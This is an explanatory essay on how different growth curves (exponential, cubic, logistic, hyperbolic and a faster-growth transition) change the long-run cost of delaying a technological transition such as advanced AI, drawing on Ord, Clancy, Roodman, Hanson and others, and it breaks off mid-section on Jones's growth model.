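# Growth Models and Whether the Date of a Technological Transition Matters in the Long Run

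## The question and the ideas it rests on

Growth models are simplified mathematical descriptions of how a society's output, population or technology changes over time. Economists mostly apply them to years or decades. Over thousands or billions of years, the same models bear on the ethical question of how much it matters when a society reaches a given stage of development, if it will get there anyway. The question arises most often about technological transitions, which are changes that move the economy to a faster rate of growth. Farming and industry are the usual historical examples, and advanced AI may be the next.

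The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which asks what humanity loses if it settles space later than it could. Paul Christiano asked it about progress in general in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) and returned to it in 2014. The philosopher Toby Ord took it up again in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought.

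### A transition 300 years late

Suppose a technological transition that would have happened now happens 300 years later. Nothing changes during the delay, and then everything happens as it would have without it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one possible transition, in which AI compresses the next century's technological progress into ten years.

By one calculation, the loss from a 300-year delay looks enormous. If output grows by 3 percent a year after the transition, a modest rate for such an event, it doubles about every 23 years, or almost 13 times in 300 years. Once both worlds have made the transition, the delayed world produces about 1/7,100 as much as the other for as long as the growth lasts.

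Another calculation makes the loss look trivial. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years. If a civilisation spends almost all of that time at one high and stable level of prosperity, a loss of 300 years is about 0.00003 percent of the total.

A billion years is a round but defensible figure. According to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), Earth's present orbit will fall outside the habitable zone in about a billion years as the Sun brightens. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) models the climate and the carbon cycle together and finds it very likely that complex life on land has more than a billion years left. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a three-dimensional climate model and conclude that photosynthetic life could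 last another 1.8 billion years. Using their figure reduces the loss to about 0.00002 percent, a difference too small to matter here.

Assumptions that have nothing to do with the Sun make a much larger difference. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years. Three hundred years is 0.03 percent of that, but 30 percent of civilisation's future if it has only a thousand years left. If civilisation spreads to other stars, it could last at least a thousand times longer than Earth stays habitable.

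The arithmetic is right in both calculations. They differ in what they assume about growth and in what they count as the loss.

### Growth rates and growth curves

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. The doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage when the rate is low. At 1 percent a year a quantity doubles in about 70 years, and at 2 percent in about 35. Over 300 years, small differences in the rate produce very large differences in output. Growth at 1 percent multiplies output by about 20, at 2 percent by 380, and at 3 percent by 7,100.

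Numbers that range so widely do not fit on an ordinary graph, so economists often plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time never changes. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows this way. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and a delay produces a second line parallel to the first. The factor of 7,100 never shrinks because the two lines stay the same distance apart.

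In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. If an economy takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, and so on, the periods add up to 200 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 200. No real economy can do that, so something must break the pattern earlier. In the formula, though, a 300-year delay moves the date when it reaches infinity from year 200 to year 500, and between those dates, comparing the two paths gives no finite answer.

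In power-law growth, a quantity is proportional to a fixed power of the time elapsed, such as its cube, and its percentage growth rate falls over time. A cubic quantity grows by about 3 percent between year 100 and year 101, but by only 0.3 percent between year 1,000 and year 1,001. Ord suggests a cubic curve for a civilisation that spreads outward through space, because the volume within its reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. On a logarithmic scale, the curve keeps rising but gets flatter, and a copy that starts later gets steadily closer to the original.

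A plateau is a level at which growth stops because it has reached a physical or technical limit. The share of homes with electricity, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent. If one country connects its last home in 1950 and another does so in 2250, both will have the same share in 2300. But the second country will have spent three centuries with fewer of its homes connected, and no later progress makes up for what its people went without.

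### From output to value

Output is a poor measure of what most people care about. A better candidate is value per year, the amount of good a civilisation realises in a given year. Ord plots this as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A civilisation that realises 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years has the same total, 10,000 units, as one that realises 1 unit a year for 10,000 years.

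What goes into a unit depends on one's ethics. For a classical utilitarian, it is happiness minus suffering, summed over everyone alive. Others may add knowledge, art or the state of the natural world, or subtract something for inequality. The method requires only that the amounts be roughly quantitative and that each belong to a particular time, so that one can add up the years. A theory that judges history by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives fails the second condition, because the contribution of one century then depends on who lives in all the others.

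The loss from a delay can be much smaller when measured in value rather than output. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. In the 300-year case at 3 percent growth, people in the delayed world are then 13 of these equal steps behind, which may be a serious loss but does not make their lives 7,100 times worse. If value instead rises in proportion to the number of people, and population grows along with output, the delay again reduces value by a large factor. Ord thinks that value per year has probably grown exponentially on theories that make value proportional to population, and probably has not on most others.

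Pure time discounting means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a life saved 300 years from now counts for about a twentieth of a life saved today. Anyone who discounts this way has a simple reason to regret the 300-year delay, since it cuts the weight of everything after the transition by 95 percent, even if the delay does no other harm.

Two more ordinary reasons for discounting are easy to confuse with this one. Economists discount future money partly because later recipients will probably be richer and will gain less from each dollar, and partly because a future benefit may never arrive. Both reasons concern how much good is likely to come about, so an analysis that counts value directly can include them without discounting value just because it comes later.

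Ord sets the pure discount rate at zero, in line with most moral philosophers and with economists such as Frank Ramsey and Arthur Pigou. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others. Without discounting, the sum of value over an endless future can be infinite, and infinite totals are hard to compare, so he considers only futures that end at some date, however remote. With a zero rate, a delay is bad only if it reduces total value, which is the harder and more interesting case to make.

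### Delay, slow-down and change of destination

People use phrases such as "holding back progress" for at least three different changes, with very different long-run effects.

A *delay* is a one-time shift in which every later stage of development arrives the same number of years late and nothing else changes. On a graph, the whole future curve moves to the right. Ord proposes filling the gap this leaves with a flat line at the present level, which is why the world stands still in the 300-year case. Science, population, culture and moral norms must all shift by the same amount, which Forethought's essay describes as moving "the entire internal clock of civilisation". If technology alone stops for 300 years while laws and institutions keep developing, the new technology arrives in a world with different laws and institutions, so the change is no longer a pure delay.

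A *slow-down* is a permanently lower rate of progress. It stretches the curve instead of shifting it, so the distance between the two paths keeps growing. With a slow-down of 1 percent, a society needs 101 years for progress that would otherwise have taken 100. After 30,000 years' worth of development, it is 300 years behind, as far as a halt of three centuries would have put it. After a billion years' worth, it is 10 million years behind.

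It can be hard to tell a delay from a slow-down while it is happening. In the first century of the 300-year case, an observer would see only an economy that fails to speed up. Which one it turns out to be depends on whether the transition eventually comes. Ord thinks that farming was bound to come, since people in at least five parts of the world took it up independently, so preventing it in one place would have caused a delay at most. Scholars disagree more about whether industry was bound to come, and it might never have begun if it had not begun as it did.

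The remaining possibility is a *change in which future arrives*, where the curve takes on a different shape or height, or ends early. The clearest examples involve existential risk, which Bostrom defines as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Permanence distinguishes these outcomes from delays. A pandemic that kills everyone ends the curve. One that kills half of humanity is horrific, but if the survivors rebuild within 300 years and then carry on much as before, its long-run effect is that of a delay.

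The value of this sort of change is proportional to the value of the entire future. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century and a policy raises it to 81 percent, the expected value of the future rises by 1.25 percent, however long or rich that future is. Lasting changes in a civilisation's values can work the same way. If those values become fixed at some point, an improvement made just before then might make every later year 1 percent better.

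Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that the general path along which our descendants develop matters most in expectation, so he gives priority to changes in that path. The reference entry *Speeding up development* credits him with distinguishing these "trajectory changes" from faster development and from "proximate benefits", which are fairly predictable short-run goods such as curing a child's blindness.

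### Four ways to measure a delay

Even when two people agree that a change is a pure delay, they may disagree about whether it is small, because they have different measurements in mind. There are four in common use:

- The *gap* is the difference in level between the two paths at a given date.
- The *ratio* is the punctual path's level divided by the delayed path's level at that date.
- The *catch-up lag* is the number of years by which the delayed path trails in reaching the same level.
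- The *share of total value lost* compares the areas under the two curves, from the present to the end.

A simple example shows how they differ. Suppose value per year starts at zero and rises by one unit every year, while on the delayed path it stays at zero for 300 years and then rises at the same rate.

| Measurement | At year 1,000 | At year 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 300 units | 300 units |
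| Ratio | 1.43 | 1.0003 |
| Catch-up lag | 300 years | 300 years |
| Share of total value lost, if the future ends then | 51% | 0.06% |

The share of the total lost to a given delay falls from half in a short future to almost zero in a long one, while the gap and the lag do not change.

The lag need not equal the length of the wait. In the 300-year case it does, because the economy doesn't grow before the transition. Suppose instead that the old economy grows at 3 percent a year during the wait, and that output doubles every year once the transition comes. The delayed world then enters the transition with output 13 doublings higher than the world that didn't wait had when it entered. That world needed only 13 years to make those doublings, so the lag is about 287 years. Growth during the wait shortens the lag only slightly because growth after the transition is so much faster.

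The share of total value is the measurement closest to the ethical question, but it requires the most assumptions, because it depends on when the future ends and whether the delay moves that date. A delay can also be large by this measurement. If value per year grew by 3 percent a year until a fixed end in the distant future, the delayed world would lose 99.99 percent of its total value. The choice of measurement therefore does not explain the whole disagreement between the first calculation, which gave a ratio of 7,100, and the second, which gave a share of 0.00003 percent.

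## What a delay costs under different growth curves

The rest of the disagreement comes from the growth curve. On some curves, a world that stops growing for 300 years may then stay, for as long as growth lasts, 400 times poorer than it would have been without the delay. On others, it comes within a few percent of where it would have been, or catches up completely. All three results follow from the same mathematics.

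### How a delay moves the curve

Let y be the level of output and dy/dt the speed at which it rises, in units per year. Many growth models have the form

dy/dt = f(y)

where f is a rule that gives the speed of growth from the present level and nothing else. In the simplest example, dy/dt = 0.02y, output always rises by 2 percent of itself per year. An economy that follows such a rule grows at the same speed from a given level whether it gets there in 2100 or in 2400.

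Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this form to study how quickly AI systems might improve themselves, and works out how long a climb takes. Divide the climb into small steps of size dy. At level y the economy gains f(y) units a year, so each step takes dy/f(y) years. Adding up the steps between a starting level y₀ and a higher level y₁ gives

time taken = ∫ dy/f(y), from y₀ to y₁.

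If a delay holds output at y₀ for d years and growth then resumes, output reaches every later level exactly d years late. Output at time t is y(t) without the delay and y(t − d) with it. This calculation does not include a calendar date.

For a short delay of d years, the delayed world trails by about d times the current growth rate, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year is about 2 percent behind after a one-year delay. If growth later slows to 1 percent, the same delay leaves it only 1 percent behind. The approximation fails for a delay of three centuries, which requires putting the actual curve into y(t − d).

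The result also requires that everything that drives growth stops during the delay. Ord describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas depend on both the number of researchers and the ideas people already have. In a simplified version, each researcher adds a fixed amount of knowledge a year and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, so knowledge also grows by 1 percent a year. Suppose research stops for 300 years while the population keeps growing. When research resumes, there are 20 times as many people to do it. Three centuries later, the delayed world has 95 percent as much knowledge as it would have had without the delay, and the percentage gap keeps shrinking.

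Jones suggests, however, that technology allowed the population to grow. In that case, a halt to technology also halts growth in the number of researchers, and the delayed world stays 300 years behind. The calculations below assume that both halt completely, and they compare the two worlds after growth resumes in the delayed one.

### Exponential growth

If output grows continuously at a steady 2 percent a year, it is proportional to e^(0.02t), with t in years. A 300-year delay replaces t with t − 300, which divides output at every later date by e^6, or about 403. (With annual compounding, the factor would be about 380.) The absolute gap in output grows by 2 percent a year forever.

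On a logarithmic scale, by contrast, the same delay leaves a fixed gap that shrinks as a share of the growth achieved. By year 10,000, the natural logarithm of output has risen by 200 without the delay and by 194 with it, so the gap of 6 is 3 percent of the growth. It was 30 percent in year 1,000 and would be 0.03 percent in year 1,000,000.

A person can assume exponential growth and still think that a delay of a few centuries matters little, but only if value rises with the logarithm of output. Value per year then rises linearly. If it starts at zero and the future ends in year 10,000, the delay removes about 6 percent of total value. If value instead rises in proportion to output, the delay removes 99.8 percent.

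Ord uses chess to show how much depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating, but exponentially when measured by odds. With output and value, we could at least settle the choice of scale by asking how much good an extra unit of output does.

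The catch-up lag is the same whether we measure output or its logarithm, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about the gap and the ratio. Any measure that rises whenever output rises will reach each of its levels 300 years late.

Ten thousand years of 2 percent annual growth would multiply output by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must fall below that rate long before then, and the cost of a delay depends heavily on how it does so.

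### Growth that slows down

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argue that economists too often treat exponential growth and stagnation as the only two possibilities. They propose a single formula that covers both, along with everything in between:

y(t) = y₀(1 + αβt)^(1/β)

Here α is the initial growth rate and β, the "damping coefficient", sets how strongly growth slows as output rises. When β = 0, growth is exponential. When β = 1, output rises in a straight line, and when β = 1/3, it follows a cubic curve in the long run. In the limit of infinite β, output does not grow. For every finite β above zero, the growth rate falls towards zero, but output still grows without limit.

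If output is proportional to the cube of the years elapsed, a world without a 300-year delay has 2.9 times the output of the delayed world in year 1,000, 1.10 times in year 10,000 and 1.0009 times in year 1,000,000. The ratio tends to 1, but the absolute gap keeps growing, and in year 10,000 it is 133 times as large as in year 1,000.

How soon the ratio falls also matters, and it depends on the damping coefficient. Groth and colleagues estimate a coefficient of 0.17 for the United Kingdom's output per person after 1951, with growth starting at 2.3 percent. If that curve continued, a 300-year delay would leave a ratio of about 5 after a thousand years and 1.2 after ten thousand. Without damping, the ratio would stay at about 1,000. With a coefficient of 0.001 and growth starting at 2 percent, the ratio would still be 365 after a thousand years and would take about a million years to fall to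 1.3.

The ratio between the two worlds stays constant forever only if the coefficient is exactly zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, because the slightest change in either direction gives a different long-run result. Below zero, growth becomes explosive. No measurement could show that the coefficient is exactly zero, so anyone who claims that a delay leaves a permanent ratio is always partly assuming the form of the equation. Over a few centuries, though, a very small coefficient gives nearly the same result as zero.

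### A plateau

The delayed world catches up with the undelayed one once both reach the ceiling on output, but in most models output approaches that ceiling only gradually. The standard example is logistic growth, dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K), where y is output, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when output is far below K.

Suppose k is 2 percent and output starts at 1 percent of the ceiling. The world without the delay reaches 80 percent of the ceiling in year 300 and 99.94 percent in year 600. The delayed world reaches those levels in years 600 and 900. By year 900, the two worlds' output differs by less than 0.1 percent of the ceiling.

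Ord gives a simple way to calculate the value lost in the meantime when the future ends on a fixed date. A delay removes the last d years of the punctual world's future and adds d years at the present level, so the loss is roughly

(final value per year − present value per year) × d.

If life at the plateau has 100 times the value per year that it has now, a 300-year delay loses 300 × 99, or 29,700 times the value of the present year. That loss is large by ordinary standards, but it is the same size whether the future lasts ten thousand years or a billion. Its share of the future's total value is about 3 percent in the first case and 0.00003 percent in the second.

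The formula also explains why exponential growth gives such a different answer. When value grows by 2 percent a year until a fixed end, the last 300 years contain 99.8 percent of all the value, and the delay removes those years. On a plateau, the last 300 years contain about as much value as any other 300 years.

### Hyperbolic growth

The simplest rule for hyperbolic growth is dy/dt = ay², which gives

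y(t) = 1/(a(T − t))

where a is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth rate at any time is one divided by the number of years left until T. A 300-year delay moves T to T + 300, so the ratio between the two worlds is (T − t + 300)/(T − t).

A thousand years before T, the ratio is 1.3. Fifty years before T, when the world without the delay is growing at 2 percent a year and the delayed one at less than 0.3 percent, the ratio is 7. One year before T it is 301, and on the last day it is about 110,000. For most of history the delay looks like a modest setback, and nearly all of the apparent loss comes in the final decades.

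Taking logarithms doesn't help here, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord points out that some curves grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity at a finite date, and these also cause problems for a logarithmic view of value. One example is dy/dt = ky ln y, where y is output and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this rule, the logarithm of output grows exponentially. If it doubles every 100 years, then after a 300-year delay the logarithm of output is always an eighth of what it would have been without the delay. Someone who values the logarithm of output would therefore count the delay as losing seven-eighths of the value of every later year.

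An infinite ratio can also result from an unsuitable measure. Ord's example is mean time between failures, the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. A perfectly reliable system has an infinite mean time between failures. A rival that still fails on one task in a hundred is infinitely far behind on that measure, though its success rate is only one percentage point lower. The loss from a delay in reaching perfect reliability is finite, but mean time between failures can't measure it.

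Where the quantity is output, Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it to become infinite. He treats T as the date by which some factor the model leaves out must have taken over. For AI that improves AI, he thinks the likely factor is the time needed to design, build and test a better system, which can shrink but probably not to zero. If each round also improves the system by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a faster exponential, and then slows as it nears a ceiling. This is close to the usual picture of a technological transition.

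### A transition that comes late

Suppose output grows at rate g₁ before a transition and g₂ after it. The old economy keeps growing at g₁ during a delay of d years, so the catch-up lag is shorter than the delay, as in the earlier example.

If the punctual world makes the transition in year 0 with output of 1, it has e^(g₂t) in year t. The delayed world has grown to e^(g₁d) by the time of its own transition and then grows at the new rate for the remaining t − d years. Comparing the two gives

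- delayed output ÷ punctual output = e^(−(g₂ − g₁)d)
- catch-up lag = d(1 − g₁/g₂).

If growth is 2 percent before the transition and 30 percent after it, a world that transitions on time will have e^84, or about 3 × 10^36, times the output of a world that transitions 300 years late, once both are growing at the new rate. The catch-up lag is 280 years. It is 20 years shorter than the delay because 300 years of growth at 2 percent multiply output by about 400, which takes 20 years at 30 percent.

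The lag depends on how much the transition raises growth. If growth rose from 2 to only 3 percent, the lag would be 100 years and the ratio 20. If it rose to 10 percent, the lag would be 240 years. As g₂ rises, the lag approaches the full 300 years and the ratio grows without limit.

A rate of 30 percent is at the high end of what people discuss, though it has some support. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay critical of proposals to pause AI, cites simple growth models in which AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth rates tenfold or more. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses a paper by Jones, is more cautious. It allows for rapid progress in AI but predicts that the effect on total growth will look fairly modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades. A slow start would change little here.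 If growth takes 20 years to reach the new rate, it does so with or without the delay, and the formulas for the ratio and the lag give the same results once the build-up is over.

A ceiling on output changes the result far more. Suppose growth stops when output reaches 10^20 times its level at the punctual transition. At 30 percent a year, the punctual world reaches this ceiling after about 154 years. The delayed world starts its transition in year 300 and reaches the ceiling around year 434. From then on, the two worlds have the same output.

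The ratio therefore peaks at about 5 × 10^18, in year 154, and never reaches 3 × 10^36. Less than three centuries after the peak, it is 1. The delayed world loses about 280 years at the ceiling. If value is proportional to output, that is a third of the total value of a future that lasts 1,000 years, and about 0.00003 percent of one that lasts a billion years. The share for a billion years is the same as in the simple plateau case, even though growth before the ceiling was much faster.

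### Discounting

All of these results give a year of value the same weight whenever it occurs. Pure time discounting changes them more than any choice of curve does. At a discount rate of 1 percent, a constant benefit of one unit a year forever is worth 100 units today, but only 5 if it starts 300 years later, which is the 95 percent cut described earlier.

The same percentage applies to other curves. With a discount rate r, postponing every later stage by d years multiplies its weight by e^(−rd). At 1 percent, a 300-year delay therefore removes about 95 percent of the value progress would have added to a world that otherwise stayed at its present level for ever. This calculation requires a finite discounted total, so it excludes value that grows by more than 1 percent a year for ever. For a civilisation that spends a billion years on a plateau, discounting at 1 percent raises the loss from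 0.00003 percent to about 95 percent.

The discount rate has a large effect on the loss. The 300-year delay eliminates 26 percent of the added value at a rate of 0.1 percent a year, and 3 percent at 0.01 percent. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, calculates that at 1 percent, one benefit today is worth about 145 equal benefits in 500 years. At 3 percent it is worth 2.6 million, and at 5 percent more than 39 billion.

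Cowen thinks few people would accept such trade-offs if the benefits were lives. He and the philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. He also argues that people who do not yet exist can't be impatient, because they are not waiting for anything. His argument seems right for well-being, but it doesn't affect the ordinary reasons for discounting money.

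A person who is unsure of the right discount rate should use a fairly low one. Cowen illustrates this with an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which rates of 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely. Averaged over the two, a benefit 300 years away has about 2.5 percent of the weight of a benefit today, the same as under a single rate of about 1.2 percent. The higher rate reduces the benefit to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the lower one.

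Cowen rejects discounting, yet concludes that people should care more about economic growth. He reasons that the difference between a free society and a totalitarian one will be much larger in a hundred years than it is today. That is true if the two societies grow at different rates, or if growth continues without limit. It doesn't follow if one society only reaches the same plateau later, because the difference eventually disappears.

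In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord points out that under discounting, reaching good things sooner can count as a gain even if people get less of them in total. An argument for speed that depends on the discount rate is therefore based on impatience, and he doubts that supporters of progress want to rely on that.

### What one year of slightly faster growth is worth

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, first published on the Abundance and Growth Blog in April 2026, the economist Matt Clancy estimated the value of a very small change in timing. He asked what it would be worth if income per person in the United States grew by 2.1 percent for one year instead of the usual 2 percent, then returned to 2 percent.

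His rough calculation adds gains in income and health. Income per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90. He assumes that 340 million Americans each receive this $90 every year for 25 years, the time an average 40-year-old has left before retirement, which comes to $765 billion. Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years per year, so 5 percent more progress for one year would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest figure in the range that the US health department uses, this is worth $479 billion. The two gains total about $1.2 trillion.

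His estimate amounts to the cost of an 18-day delay. An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes about 18 days to grow by 0.1 percent, and 5 percent of a year's progress in medicine is also 18 days' worth. With the same inputs, delaying all progress by a full year would cost the United States about $25 trillion, or roughly ten months of its output.

Clancy is open about the shortcuts. He leaves out population change, discounting and everyone not yet born, and he keeps the $90 constant although incomes are growing. Changing his inputs shows how much each one matters:

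| Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| As in the rough calculation | $1.2 trillion |
| The income gain disappears after 5 years | $0.6 trillion |
| The income gain rises by 2 percent a year | $1.5 trillion |
| A year of life is worth $1.5 million, the top of the official range | $3.3 trillion |
| The income gain rises by 2 percent a year and lasts for 300 years | $580 trillion |

Without discounting, the time horizon has by far the largest effect. At a 4 percent interest rate, the income gain over 300 years is worth only about $1.5 trillion today. Clancy's fuller model, which discounts later benefits and counts future people, again gives $1.2 trillion with its default settings. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), this model follows both paths for 300 years and expresses the gain as the amount of cash today that would make people equally well off.

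The estimate also assumes that the gain lasts. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. The comparison is correct for exponential growth, in which a lead of 18 days is always worth 0.1 percent of income. If growth slowed to 1 percent, the same lead would be worth 0.05 percent, and at a plateau it would be worth nothing. Over 25 years the difference between these curves is probably small, so the estimate is reasonable for the people it covers but of little use for judging the long run.

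Krier (2026) cites the estimate in an argument against pausing AI. He describes the gain in income as permanent, and adds that a pause would prolong poverty and allow more deaths. He accepts that delaying a technology might sometimes be right, but thinks this would require strong evidence. His concern for people alive in the next few decades doesn't depend on the later shape of the growth curve. But the trillion-dollar figure isn't evidence that a delay matters much to the whole future. If a civilisation spends a billion years on a plateau, 18 days is about 0.000000005 percent of that time.

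### The curves compared

The table applies a 300-year delay to each curve, with no discounting and a future that ends in year 10,000 regardless of the delay. Value is proportional to output unless otherwise noted in the table. For the transition, year 0 is the date it would occur without the delay.

| Growth curve | Ratio in year 10,000 | Gap in the long run | Catch-up lag | Share of total value lost |
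|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a plateau at 100 times the starting level | 1 | Vanishes | 300 years, until both reach the plateau | 3% |
| Cubic | 1.10 | Keeps growing | 300 years | 11% |
| Exponential at 2%, value rising with the logarithm of output | 1.03 | Stays constant | 300 years | 6% |
| Exponential at 2% | 403 | Keeps growing | 300 years | 99.8% |
| Transition from 2% to 30%, no ceiling | 3 × 10^36 | Keeps growing | 280 years | Almost 100% |
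| Transition from 2% to 30%, ceiling at 10^20 times the starting level | 1 | Vanishes around year 434 | 280 years, until both reach the ceiling | 3% |
| Hyperbolic, reaching infinity before year 10,000 | No finite answer | Becomes infinite at T | 300 years | No finite answer |

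## Which growth curve the historical record supports

The historical record is mixed on which growth curve real economies follow. Growth in the world economy has sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year for the last 150 years.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years and the second took about 500. Extending that pattern gives 30 percent growth within decades, while extending only the last 150 years gives 2 percent indefinitely.

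Nobody measured world output before modern times, so for earlier dates researchers mostly estimate the population and multiply it by an income close to subsistence. One widely discussed series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people at $400 each in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. The ancient economic growth in such estimates is therefore mostly estimated population growth.

### Steps or a smooth acceleration

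In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divides history into a few long periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. He uses 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. His preferred version, from a 2000 revision, has three modes and fits the estimates with an average error of 1.7 percent. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years under industry.

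The figure for industry looks too short, since world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. In his model, the change from farming to industry was still under way. He combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a sets how abrupt the change is. A large value gives a sudden switch, and a value near zero gives a slow one. The best fit is 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour and so replaced it, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

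Each new mode doubled output about 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next change is of similar size, output will then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and Hanson thinks this could happen within a century. The abstract of a later version of the paper gives the doubling time in days. These forecasts are less precise than they look, because a simple sum of four exponentials fits almost as well and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to 4 years. Hanson also tested both models on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model forecast only 22-fold.

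The main rival account replaces separate growth modes with a feedback loop, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. Growth accelerates because any number of people can use the same idea at once. David Roodman gives an example in a post for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. It can then invest four times as much in the next generation, which is enough to triple every input and multiply output by nine.

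Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits this idea to world output since 10,000 BC. Without the random shocks and depreciation that he also includes, his equation is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and follows the simple hyperbolic rule of the last section if B is 1. Kremer's estimate for population was about 1.2, and Roodman's for output is 0.55. Any value above zero takes the smooth curve to infinity at a finite date. Roodman's median date is 2047, and the fitted model leaves only one chance in 10^69 that output never gets there.

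Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. A similar curve, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and could collapse as well as take off. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, a simulated take-off ends with output falling to zero. He concludes that conventional forecasts underestimate the chance of a large change in either direction.

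His own tests show where the smooth curve fails. He refitted the model using only the data before each date and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also well above the median. Since 1990 it has been well below the median. The smooth curve implies growth of nearly 9 percent a year in 2026, whereas world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of about 3.7 percent a year.

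We would expect these errors if industry brought a single large step. Hanson's exponentials also fit his data much better than a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent. But a better fit was almost guaranteed, because his models have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

### How far to trust the early numbers

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind the smooth curve and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The best-supported datasets fit the curve somewhat poorly. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. He also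 suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much new ideas contributed to growth before modern times.

Paul Christiano replies that this weakens the case for smooth acceleration only a little. He accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the AD 1 population could remove the apparent speed-up after that date. But growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and he thinks a model made of a few exponentials fits that period badly. He adds that the belief in sudden revolutions rests on the same sort of guesswork as the figures Garfinkel rejects.

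Christiano is right that the acceleration after 1500 is the best evidence available, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Davidson points out that one slow transition lasting several centuries would look much the same.

To check whether errors in the early data could change his result, Roodman raised and lowered the figures by up to a factor of 2.7, with the largest changes for the earliest dates. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050, so his result holds if the early estimates are all too high or all too low. The test doesn't show whether it holds if the people who made the estimates filled gaps by assuming steady growth. The starting date matters far more. When Roodman starts the data a million years ago, the fitted model gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off.

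Kremer also had some evidence that doesn't depend on the exact numbers, from a comparison of five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Davidson reports that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match perfectly once in 120 times. However, something else could explain both. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. The match is some evidence that larger populations produce more ideas, but five regions can't show how the growth rate changed over time.

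### Why growth stopped accelerating

The feedback loop works only if extra output leads to extra people. In developed countries, it stopped doing so around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. From then on, new ideas raised incomes instead of population. Davidson argues that this is why growth in those countries stopped accelerating soon afterwards. For the world as a whole, the change came later, around the 1968 peak in population growth.

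A broken loop explains the end of the acceleration, but not why growth in income per person then stayed near 2 percent. The economist Charles Jones, whose work on ideas and researchers came up earlier, has an explanation. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out what economists call the semi-endogenous growth model:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

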